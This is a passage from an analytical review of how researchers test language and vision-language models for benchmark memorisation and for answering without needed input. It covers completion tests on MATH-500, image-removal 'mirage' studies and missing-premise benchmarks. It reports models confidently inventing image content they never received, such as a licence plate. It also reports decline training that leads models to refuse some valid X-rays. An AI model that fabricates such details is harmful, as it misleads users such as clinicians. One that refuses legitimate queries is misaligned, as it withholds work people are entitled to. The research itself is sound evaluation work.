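The controls do not match MATH-500 perfectly, however. AIME problems tend to be longer, so the same percentage usually leaves more words to restore. The false-positive rate could therefore be higher on MATH-500. Anand recommends reporting results by the number of missing words, or requiring at least 15, which would reduce this problem.

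### Calibration against other model families

Before the main experiment, Anand predicted that phrases shared by many problems would explain at least 30% of the flags. "Express your answer as a common fraction", for example, occurs 6,519 times in the training data of OLMo-2. To test this, he compared each continuation with the endings of other problems of similar length. If a continuation matched some of those endings about as well as it matched the ending of its own problem, common phrasing could explain the flag. This was the case for only 21% of the 384 flags, so the prediction failed.

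Anand attributes most of the remaining flags on short endings to features of the particular problem. For example, its last words may repeat a quantity already defined in the prefix. But a model that had memorised the problem would produce the same result, so the comparison with other endings cannot show whether the model predicted the ending or remembered it.

He therefore compared each model with models from other families. If unrelated models restore the same ending, it is probably predictable. He called a flag *specific* if the model's ROUGE-L score was at least 0.75 and the median score of the models from other families was below 0.5. In the pencil question, most models would restore "much change does she get?", so a flag for that ending would not be specific. If only one model continued "at 3 dollars each. Maya" with "buys 4 pencils and pays with a 20-dollar note", its flag would be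 specific.

| Model | All flags at 40%, 60% and 80% prefixes | Specific flags at 40%, 60% and 80% prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.0%, 22.6%, 35.8% | 9.8%, 11.4%, 12.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.8%, 9.8%, 19.2% | 0.2%, 1.6%, 3.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 2.4%, 8.0%, 18.2% | 0.4%, 1.6%, 1.8% |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's total flag rate nearly tripled between the shortest and longest prefixes, but its specific rate hardly changed. We would expect this if longer prefixes mostly added endings that any model could guess. The smaller Qwen2.5 model's specific rate, between 3.6% and 6.4%, was also higher than those of the other families.

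Calibration removes flags for problems that several models have memorised as well as for those they can all guess. MATH-500 is public, and model families that trained on the same problem may all restore it. Specific flags are therefore less suited to estimating how much a model has memorised than to showing that it has memorised more than others.

The families in the audit are also not fully independent. For a Qwen2.5-Instruct model, the comparison group was two distilled versions of Qwen2.5-Math, two Qwen3 models and one Olmo model. Four of these five come from the Qwen line, so they may share training data with the model under test. If they recalled the same problems, the calibration would understate what Qwen2.5 had memorised. Adding more models from unrelated developers to the comparison group would reduce this risk.

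### Clean results from models with contaminated ancestors

A model can also do badly on a completion test despite contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems exactly. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training that model further, completed only 2.6%. Anand thinks the distilled model may have lost the ability to recite the problems while keeping some benefit from the contamination, but he does not claim to have shown this. If the model has instead forgotten the problems, the low score would accurately reflect what it remembers but could still mislead someone asking what was in its training data.

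Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen3-14B-Base reproduced the rest exactly for 43.6% of problems, while Qwen3-14B, which had further training, did so for 7.4%. Without the chat template, both models solved 74% of the full problems, but when given only the first 60%, the base model answered 49.6% correctly and Qwen3-14B answered 24.8% correctly. Anand tested only models with further training, so the low rates he found for Qwen3 are poor evidence that its original training data was free of benchmark problems. He plans to test base models too.

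Ideally, researchers would check the test against a model whose training data they could search. Olmo 3's data is public but not indexed, so Anand searched OLMo-2's data and DCLM-baseline, a large collection of web text, instead. He took a 15-word passage from each MATH-500 problem that was long enough and found 183 of the 346 passages in OLMo-2's data. With a 60% prefix, the test flagged Olmo 3 on 1 of the 28 problems whose passages occurred in DCLM-baseline, and on 16 of the 163 whose passages occurred in neither collection. If the flags reflected memory, the first group should have had the higher rate. But one flag among 28 problems is very little evidence, and Olmo 3's developers had removed copies of MATH problems from the later stages of its training data.

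The audit also has only 60 control problems, so each model's false-positive rate is uncertain by several percentage points. Even a model with no exact matches could have a true rate of up to about 6%. The audit covers only mathematics and uses one version of ROUGE-L.

Rewording the problems can also defeat a completion test. Lan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of each problem and kept the best of 16 continuations. On MATH, the average ROUGE-L score fell from 0.621 on the original problems to 0.267 on paraphrases. The model had trained on the originals, but nobody could expect it to reproduce wording that was not in its training data. A developer could make a model look similarly uncontaminated by training it on paraphrases and letting others test it on the originals.

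Lan and colleagues propose looking for memorised answers instead of memorised wording. They make the model answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning, and compare its accuracy on the original problems with its accuracy on versions with different numbers. On MATH problems from its training data, the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math scored 49% on the originals, 43% on paraphrases with the same numbers and 31% on reworded versions with new numbers. On GSM1K, a set of problems newer than the model, it scored 23% on the originals and 22% with new numbers. The gap on MATH is therefore unlikely to come from the new numbers being harder, and it remains after rewording that defeats the completion test. The method needs problems whose numbers researchers can change without making the problems harder.

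*LogitTrace* reports both false positives and false negatives in a completion test on four models. The test flagged 9% to 14% of the supposedly clean problems, and only 4% to 19% of those labelled contaminated once they had been reworded. It flagged all of the contaminated problems in their original wording, but this isn't evidence that the test is accurate, because the researchers had selected those problems for being ones the models could complete exactly. Since the models also completed some of the clean problems, a few of those labelled contaminated may just have been easy to predict.

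### A problem reduced to keywords

Reducing a problem to keywords removes its original wording but may leave everything needed to solve it, unlike a prefix, which is the original text with the end missing. The keyword example in *LogitTrace* is such a case, though the paper treats it as direct recall. The original problem is to find the smallest angle through which a regular pentagon must turn about its centre to coincide with its original position. The researchers cut this to "minimum rotation degrees, regular pentagon, symmetry", and the model answered 72 degrees.

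But the keywords still define the problem. A pentagon has five sides, and anyone who knows the rule can divide 360 by 5 to get 72, so the argument from success does not apply.

Two other examples in the paper suggest that the model was using the rule. It correctly answered 60 degrees for a hexagon. When asked about a "regular 4.5-sided polygon", it noted that a polygon must have a whole number of sides, but still divided 360 by 4.5 and answered 80 degrees. The researchers read this as reliance on pattern matching. The model should probably have said that the question made no sense, but it is hard to see how it could have memorised the answer to such an odd question.

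A better test would remove the word that determines the answer. "Minimum rotation degrees, regular polygon, symmetry" does not give the number of sides, so an answer of 72 would come from either a guess or memorisation of the original pentagon problem. Researchers could distinguish the two by repeating the test on many problems, including some written after the model was trained.

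## Medical and general visual questions without the image

Researchers can run a similar test on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, by removing the picture from a question and leaving the text unchanged. A model asked what a chest X-ray shows, but not given the X-ray, can use only the question's wording, the answer options and its general knowledge.

In *Mirage*, a Stanford University study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of the time on six benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. They also tended to describe images that nobody had sent. When asked for a licence plate number, Gemini 3 Pro answered "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. Asadi and colleagues use *mirage* for an answer that describes visual details without an image and without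 any sign of doubt.

A model that makes up a licence plate when it has no image has made an error, whatever the cause. The accuracy figures are much harder to interpret, because a correct answer without the image may come from a lucky guess, medical knowledge, surface cues or memorisation.

### The mirage score

The four models were Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Three of the benchmarks were medical: VQA-RAD on radiology, MicroVQA on microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM on medicine in general. The others were MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, and two sets of questions about videos. Asadi and colleagues divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them to get a *mirage score*, which is the same as the retention ratio. The average score across the models ranged from 60% to 99% depending on the benchmark, with the medical benchmarks at the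 upper end.

The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI models confidently describe images they never saw*, concludes that the images contributed only the remaining 20% to 30% of performance. But the mirage score, like any retention ratio, is not corrected for guessing, and VQA-RAD's test consists of 430 yes/no questions. If a model scores 70% with images, guessing at random would score about 50% without them, giving a mirage score of 71%.

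In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the open model LLaVA scored 94% on 300 yes/no questions with images. Without the images, it answered "no" every time and scored 50%, which is chance. Its retention ratio is still 53% (50/94), although it lost all of its accuracy above chance.

Correcting for chance also matters on multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.1 answered 456 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions correctly (43.8%) without images and scored 61.5% with them, so its mirage score is 71%. Asadi and colleagues describe the questions as having options A to E. With a chance level of 20%, GPT-5.1 would keep 57% of its above-chance performance without images. However, *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark, gives a random baseline of 22.0%, so some questions must have fewer than five options. With that baseline, the figure is 55%.

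The table shows the same calculation for every model and benchmark for which Asadi and colleagues give exact counts. It uses a chance level of 20% for MedXpertQA-MM and 25% for MMMU-Pro, based on the number of options they report.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 55% |
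| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 55% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 22% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
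| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

Asadi and colleagues also claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. Their own counts for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this. It scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them, and on MedXpertQA-MM it scored 37.9% and gained 39.9 points. These counts come from a later experiment, so they may belong to a different run. On yes/no questions the claim would mean little anyway, because random guessing scores 50% on average and images can't add more than another 50 points to that.

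Gemini 3 Pro's three mirage scores in the table average 50%. To average 70% over all six benchmarks, the model would have to keep about 90% of its accuracy on VQA-RAD and the two video sets. The headline figure therefore depends a good deal on which benchmarks are included.

### Questions that do not need their image

A high score, even after correction for chance, supports the argument from success only if the questions need their images, and many do not. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. It attributes these scores to wording that leaves only one plausible answer and to questions that can be answered from general knowledge. Test designers can write questions that depend more on the image. On the basic questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image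 lowered the scores of the six models tested by 34 to 61 points.

Burgess and colleagues tried to rid MicroVQA of questions that could be answered without the image. Twelve biologists wrote the original questions, and a language model turned them into multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o scored 93% on this first version without the images, because many wrong options were vague or easy to rule out with general knowledge of biology. The team then had one model answer each question and explain its strategy, and another rewrite the question so that the strategy would no longer work.

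The rewriting made the benchmark much harder, but some of the questions still mainly test scientific judgement. In 230 of them, the task is to propose an experiment, such as a change that would make a high-resolution structure more likely. A biologist could probably reject some bad proposals without seeing the image, and a model that does so is using knowledge the benchmark was meant to test.

Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft ran an image-removal test before the Stanford study and reported it in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025). They used two sets of multiple-choice questions about medical cases, one from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and one from the medical journal JAMA. Each question combined a short case description with one or more images.

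| Model | NEJM, with images | NEJM, without | JAMA, with images | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2% | 25.3% | 38.2% | 32.6% |

Without the images, GPT-4o lost 30 points on the NEJM questions but only one on the JAMA questions. Gu and colleagues suggest that the text alone is enough to answer many of the JAMA questions. If so, the small drops on the JAMA questions don't show that the models neglect images, since a doctor who read the same descriptions might also do well.

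A stricter test used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. The text was often just "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, while guessing would score 20%. The margin of error is about seven points, so luck doesn't explain the result. Without the image, GPT-5 kept 38% of its above-chance performance.

The options seem to have supplied the missing information. When Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20% without the image and rose to 90.9% with it. The right answer was still present, so GPT-5 must have been getting some information from the original wrong options. Perhaps the right answer stood out among them. GPT-5 might also have seen the questions in training and recognised the set of options, since "What is the diagnosis?" would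 not identify a case by itself. Testing GPT-5 on questions published after its training cutoff could help to separate these explanations.

Gu and colleagues also found that shuffling the answer options lowered the three strongest models' accuracy without images by 4 to 6 points. They suspect that these models had learned where the right answer tends to appear. For GPT-5, the drop was ten questions. With images, the same three models improved by 2 to 4.6 points after shuffling, which Gu and colleagues attribute partly to random variation. The drops without images could also be random.

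### Changing the image instead of removing it

Researchers can also test whether a model uses an image by swapping it for another, much as Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote the premises of sentence pairs. Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 NEJM questions with one that matched a wrong option, so that option became the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues interpret the falls as a sign that models rely on learned links between images and answers.

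The results are also good evidence that the models use the images. A model that ignored them would give the same answers before and after the swap. If 83.3% of those answers matched the old image, at most 16.7% could match the new one. GPT-5 reached 51.7%, so it must have changed its answer to match the new image in at least 35% of cases. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of its errors may have come from replacement images that were harder to read. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

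The word "mask" has a different meaning in some medical studies. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, tested six models on 58 images of breast tissue. In their "MASK" condition, the models saw a segmentation mask, a black-and-white map of cell nuclei, instead of the original image. Average accuracy fell from 69.4% to 49.6%, below the majority baseline of 55.2%.

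The maps left out colour, texture, glands and some of the nuclei. Without these, even an expert might not have been able to tell cancer from healthy tissue, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the models had been looking at the wrong features. Their accuracy on the maps also doesn't show how well they could do with no image at all.

### A text-only model trained on X-ray questions

Asadi and colleagues also tested how well a model could learn to answer a radiology benchmark from text alone. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a very large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On the benchmark's private test set, it beat all the frontier models in the comparison and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

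Memorisation of the test questions is an unlikely explanation, because the test set was private and the original Qwen model came out about nine months before ReXVQA. But the model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same benchmark, practice the radiologists did not have, so it could learn which answers tend to go with which wording.

The result is strong evidence that ReXVQA is a poor measure of how well models read X-rays. Like the results from classifiers trained on hypotheses alone, it is much weaker evidence about how other models reached their scores.

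The model also wrote explanations for its answers, and Asadi and colleagues could not tell some of them apart from the benchmark's own. The model had never been given an X-ray, so a fluent description of one in a model's reasoning is not evidence that it used the image.

### Removal with and without notice

In the main experiment, Asadi and colleagues did not tell the models that the images were missing. They used the same MicroVQA prompt with and without the images. In it, they described the model as an expert in microscopy image analysis, asked it to answer "based on the microscopy image" and required it to choose exactly one option.

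They then told GPT-5.1 in the prompt that the image had been removed and asked it to take its best guess and give a reason. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried: MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. With the longer prompt, GPT-5.1 scored lower in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, higher in 5 and the same in 2.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model relies cautiously on obvious clues in the text when told to guess, but otherwise behaves as though the image exists and draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. This is possible, since imagining a typical image might help a model recall related facts. They acknowledge that they have inferred this mechanism rather than observed it.

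The longer prompt also changed several things at once, and it contradicted the earlier instruction to use the image. GPT-5.1 may have declined more often, or the request for a reason may have changed how it chose its answers. Researchers could separate these effects by adding one instruction at a time. They would also need to test more models.

A model's accuracy without the image therefore depends on the prompt. GPT-5.1 had the same questions, options and knowledge in both conditions, but its accuracy differed. When Balepur and colleagues removed the question instead of the image, a change of prompt similarly lowered one model's accuracy by seven points. Benchmark designers often ask a model to guess without the image to find questions that don't need one. The GPT-5.1 results suggest that this method will miss some of those questions.

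Without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the dataset. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned the dataset's patterns or seen leaked test questions. The name might also have made the model more likely to answer despite the missing image, because it marked the prompt as a test question.

### The B-Clean filter

Asadi and colleagues propose *B-Clean*, a method for making an existing benchmark depend more on its images. Every model in the comparison first answers all the questions without images. The researchers then drop each question that at least one model got right, and test the models with images on the rest. The table shows accuracy with images before and after filtering.

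| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The filter removed about three-quarters of each benchmark, but it removes questions that a model guessed correctly as well as those that can be answered from the text. If three models guess at random among five options, the probability that all three miss a question is 0.8³, or 51.2%, so the filter would remove 48.8% of questions on average even if the text contained no clues to the answers. With ten models guessing at random, it would remove 89%.

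Luck may account for much of the removal on MicroVQA. If the three models' successes without images had been unrelated, the filter would have removed 79% of the questions, and it removed 77%. If all three had been answering the same easy questions from the text, their successes would have overlapped more and the filter would have removed fewer. The successes overlapped somewhat more on the other two benchmarks.

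B-Clean also discards many questions that are good evidence of visual ability. Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.8% on the full MicroVQA with images, or about 717 correct answers. About 56 of these were on the 240 questions that the filter kept, so about 661 were on questions it removed. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro answered only 335 questions correctly. If these figures come from the same runs, it answered at least about 326 of the removed questions correctly only when given the image. The filter removed them because another model had answered them correctly without the image.

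GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, with a margin of error of about five points. Its true accuracy could be close to 20%, but it is probably below the 22% that Burgess and colleagues give for random answers. The filtering could cause this, because it kept only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image. If the model gives the same answer when it sees the image, perhaps because one wrong option sounds especially plausible, it will be wrong again. A model that repeated its earlier answer on 30% of these questions and guessed on the rest would score 0.7 × 22%, or 15.4%.

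Questions with a wrong answer key are also more likely to remain after filtering, since a model that gives the true answer will be marked wrong with or without the image. The same is true of questions that are too hard. A low score on the remaining questions therefore doesn't show that the model's original score came from text.

High scores are easier to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed every question in the filtered MMMU-Pro without the images but scored 68.2% with them, so the images must have helped it considerably.

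Asadi and colleagues report that filtering changed the models' ranking on two of the three benchmarks, and they think text-based answers had inflated the original rankings. On both, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places. The two models were 0.4 points apart on MedXpertQA-MM before filtering and 1.1 points apart on MMMU-Pro after filtering, so chance could explain either swap.

They warn that B-Clean scores are relative because the filter depends on which models take part. Researchers should not compare these scores with those of a model left out of the filtering. The filter also doesn't guarantee that the remaining questions need their images. Burgess and colleagues had met a related problem when they made MicroVQA's questions harder. They used GPT-4o for most of the rewriting, and its accuracy fell by 41%, compared with 35% for o1.

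Repeating the image-free test would help separate luck from knowledge. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, ran GPT-6 Astra three times on all 522 of its tasks with the images and videos removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 all three times. If each result were a coin toss, about one in seven of the tasks passed at least once would be passed all three times, or nearly 10 of the 67. Few of the 67 tasks can therefore have been reliably answerable from text, but B-Clean would drop them all.

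Dropping only the 4 would keep many more useful questions, but it would also keep any that a model can sometimes answer from the text alone. In one task, the question was what had recently created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing. The wording suggests a flood or mudslide, and GPT-6 Astra answered accordingly, adding invented details about uprooted trees that happened to match the image.

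### Declining when the image is missing

When an image is missing, the best response is usually to say so. This earns no credit when answers are scored for accuracy, and prompts that require the model to choose an option discourage it. On the 175 NEJM questions that needed an image, GPT-4o scored 3.4% without one, far below chance, because it often refused to answer. Gu and colleagues note that refusing may be the more suitable behaviour. Refusals may also explain part of GPT-4o's large drop on the full NEJM set.

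Asadi and colleagues measured this behaviour separately with 200 open-ended questions that had no images or answer options. The prompts contained only the questions, a few of which included the sentence "Answer based on the image." GPT-5 classified a reply as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. Every model tested had an average mirage rate above 60%. Adding an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised most rates to between 90% and 100%.

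The invented details varied from model to model. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, and it named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than normal findings. The test was harsh because the prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, but a medical app could send a similar message after a failed upload.

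The same models detected missing images more often in the companies' own chat apps than through an API. Adding a line stating that there was one attachment largely removed this advantage.

Refusals also depend on the question. *OneScene-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can combine several views of a scene, records explicit refusals when the images are missing. Gemma 4 refused 293 of 300 spatial-reasoning questions but only 21 of 700 counting questions. Three other open models never refused.

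In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 28 models acknowledged the missing image and withheld an answer in 9.2% of 31,248 responses. Removing the images lowered their accuracy by an average of 14.5 points. The models were prompted to answer, and some questions could be answered from the text, so the 9.2% does not measure how often the models were fooled.

Software can catch the simplest cases before a model answers. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) proposes treating a missing image as a completely black one. A pixel check then finds no variation and triggers a refusal.

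Models may also detect internally that an image is blank and still answer questions about it. *To See or To Please* (2026) tested nine models using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. At every layer, the probes could distinguish real images from blank ones. The same models still made up answers to questions about blank images at rates between 1.1% and 99.4%.

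In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirages when the image is present. They labelled a response given with the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as non-mirage-like if, without the image, the model said it couldn't answer.

On VQA-RAD, a basic probe distinguished the two labels with 75% accuracy in one model and 72% in another, on matched pairs where chance is 50%. Probes that used the difference between matched examples reached 97% and 96%. Accuracy was generally lower on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, where the text reveals more. The researchers had to leave out MicroVQA because too few of the models' responses included a statement that the image was needed.

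Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest two kinds of mirage. A model may form an internal representation of an image that isn't there, or it may answer directly from patterns in the text. They present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it by intervening in the models. The labels are also only a rough guide, because a model could guess correctly from the text, then examine the image properly and give the same answer in similar words.

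Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Training rewards a model for predicting the answer to a question about an image. They show that the best possible model that ignores images does worse on this objective than the best possible model overall by exactly

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where A is the answer, V the image and Q the question. H measures the remaining uncertainty, so the formula gives the amount of information that the image adds once the question is known. If the answer to a question is "no" nine times out of ten and the image settles it, the image adds 0.47 bits. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, it adds 1 bit. The more predictable the answers are from the text, the less a model gains by learning to look. Ordinary training data also contains no missing or mismatched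 images, so nothing teaches the model how to respond to them.

Their remedy adds such cases to training. In the main stage, the model sees each question with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same general type and a wrong image of a different type. It learns to answer when the image is correct and decline otherwise. Across ten base models, some trained more than once, the mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages on blank images disappeared, and most of the remaining ones involved wrong images of the same type, such as another patient's X-ray.

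Because only the image changes and the question stays the same, the model can't learn from the wording when to decline. In some other tests of declining, the text reveals which questions are unanswerable. According to *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026), a text-only classifier could perfectly separate answerable from unanswerable questions in one part of an existing benchmark, because the benchmark's creators had removed options to make questions unanswerable.

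The training also makes models sometimes decline to answer when the image is correct. Across four training runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point, the refusal rate on correct images ranged from 3.5% to 25%. A developer would therefore have to measure false refusals after each run, and a model that declines to answer for a quarter of valid X-rays might be of little use in a clinic.

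## Questions with a needed fact deleted or changed

A text question can lack a fact that the answer depends on, just as a visual question can lack its image. Researchers call the deleted fact a *missing premise*. In a version of the pencil question without answer options, the missing premise could be the number of pencils.

Researchers can score a model's reply against the original answer key, which still gives 8 dollars, or they can give credit for declining to answer. The same reply can score well by one method and badly by the other.

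| Reply when the number of pencils is missing | Right by the original key | Credit for abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 8 dollars | Yes | No |
| 11 dollars | No | No |
| The question doesn't give the number of pencils. | No | Yes |
| 20 − 3n dollars, where n is the number of pencils | No | Only if the marking rules allow it |
| The number is missing, but for 4 pencils it would be 8 dollars. | Yes | Yes |

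The question's text no longer determines the answer, so a model can match the original key only by recall or a lucky guess. The score against the original key therefore measures memory once researchers subtract the rate of lucky guesses, which they can estimate from new questions with the same kind of gap.

The abstention score shows whether the model detects that a fact is missing and reports it. But a model can detect the omission and still supply the fact from memory, as in the last row of the table.

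### Noticing a gap without declining

A model can also identify a missing fact and answer anyway. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models often identify a missing premise early but don't settle on that judgement. They keep generating text that revisits the question and speculates about what the user meant. Their responses were two to four times longer than their already wordy responses to complete questions, and the extra text didn't help them identify the problem. Non-reasoning models gave shorter replies and identified the gap quickly.

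An abstention score based on final answers therefore understates how often reasoning models notice a gap. Suppose a model notes in its reasoning that the number of pencils is missing, but still answers "8 dollars". Marking this as a failure makes sense when judging how useful the reply is, because a user will probably act on the final answer, but it doesn't show that the model misunderstood the question. Marking the reasoning and the final answer separately would show both whether the model noticed the gap and whether it abstained. The finding dates from April 2025, so newer reasoning models may behave differently.

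A model that declined every question would get full marks for abstention. Ahmed and colleagues encountered this problem with images, where training models to decline also made them refuse some valid questions. One remedy is to pair each incomplete question with its complete version and give credit only when the model answers the complete one correctly and declines the other. A model that always answered or always declined would then score zero.

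### Hiding a needed word or its neighbour

Han, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surface Structure*, looked at whether a model's answer changes when a needed word disappears. They started with questions that the model had answered correctly, such as "What is 50 times 20?" In one version they masked a word that determines the answer, which here was "50". In the other they masked a nearby word that doesn't, such as "is", so the answer was still 1,000. They then calculated:

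share of answers that changed with the needed word masked − share that changed with the nearby word masked

If masking the number changes 90% of a model's answers and masking "is" changes 15%, the result is the difference, 75 percentage points. Subtracting the 15% adjusts for the disruption that any mask causes, which is the control needed to answer the distribution-shift objection.

Masking the needed words lowered accuracy a great deal, while masking nearby words lowered it only slightly. Han and colleagues conclude that most of the models they tested understand the core meaning of questions, and that more accurate models do so better. They also argue that a model can be sensitive to superficial changes in wording and still understand a question, which is a fair objection to inferring a lack of understanding from failures on reworded questions.

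However, "understand" is too strong a word for what they measured. A program that looked up "50, 20, times" in a stored list would also fail without the 50 and still succeed without "is". The measure also counts any changed answer, so a model that answers 400 with no basis scores the same as one that answers that a number is missing. A high result shows that the answer depends on the right words, but not how the model gets from those words to the answer.

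### A system description with some rules hidden

*TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) gradually removed needed information. Each problem describes a machine with a fixed set of states. At every step the machine reads some yes/no inputs, produces an output and moves to its next state, following a table of rules. In the paper's illustration, a bot handles proposed changes to a computer program. A change proceeds to review only if its tests pass and a reviewer approves it. Once it is in review, the same thing happens next whatever the inputs are.

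The benchmark has two tasks:

- In *simulation*, the model receives the rules and a series of inputs, and has to give the output and next state at each step.
- In *causal attribution*, it receives the rules and a record of what happened, and has to name the inputs that were necessary for an output.

In the bot's first step, both inputs were necessary. In its second step neither was, because any inputs would have produced the same output.

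Holzer and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 50,000 of these problems because the original model scored 0% on simulation. They then tested it and DeepSeek V3.2 with all, half or a quarter of the rules visible. The table shows the percentage of steps each model got right.

| Model and task | All rules | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, simulation | 59.8% | 21.7% | 8.8% |
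| Llama 3.1 8B, attribution, all steps | 36.3% | 38.3% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, attribution, only steps with a necessary input | 15.6% | 12.6% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning, simulation | 66.9% | 42.2% | 28.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning, attribution, all steps | 71.8% | 42.9% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning, attribution, only steps with a necessary input | 24.2% | 22.4% | 24.6% |

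The fall in Llama's simulation score when the rules were hidden is good evidence that it was using them. It had trained on the same machines, though with different series of inputs, so it could have memorised how they work, but then hiding the rules would have made little difference. Formatting errors don't explain the fall either. Holzer and colleagues marked unreadable responses as wrong, but over 93% of the further-trained models' responses were readable.

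The fall doesn't show that Llama reasons badly, because a perfect solver would also do much worse. Suppose a problem has six steps, each step uses a different rule, and each rule is visible with probability p. A solver who never guesses has to stop at the first hidden rule, so on average it completes this share of the steps:

(p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵ + p⁶) / 6

That is about 16% with half the rules visible and 6% with a quarter. This estimate is rough, because the real problems had 3 to 15 steps and could use a rule more than once, but it shows that scores like Llama's 21.7% and 8.8% are not evidence of poor reasoning.

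### A score that barely moves

Llama's attribution score hardly changed when half the rules were hidden. Holzer and colleagues conclude that the models had not been using the rules to reason about causes even when every rule was visible. They point to how often the models copied, meaning that an answer listed the full condition of the rule that applied, including inputs that made no difference. Llama's answers did this on 48.1% of all steps with every rule visible, 45.2% with half and 54.5% with a quarter.

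Copying probably explains part of the result, but the model could not have copied hidden rules. Without reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2 still gave the full condition on 94.3% of steps when only a quarter of the rules were visible. The score may have held steady because the model restated the inputs from the record of what happened, which is also in the prompt and which the researchers had not hidden.

Llama's score on the steps with a necessary input was also too low to fall very far. It dropped from 15.6% to 12.2%, which is only 3.4 points but more than a fifth of the original score. The same model scores 3.7% on this measure in the main results, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence.

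DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning is an exception to the general conclusion. When half the rules were hidden, its attribution score over all steps fell from 71.8% to 42.9%. Holzer and colleagues' description of attribution as "roughly unchanged" is true of the steps with a necessary input. The model was evidently using the rules, mainly to recognise steps where no input mattered.

### Changing a fact instead of deleting it

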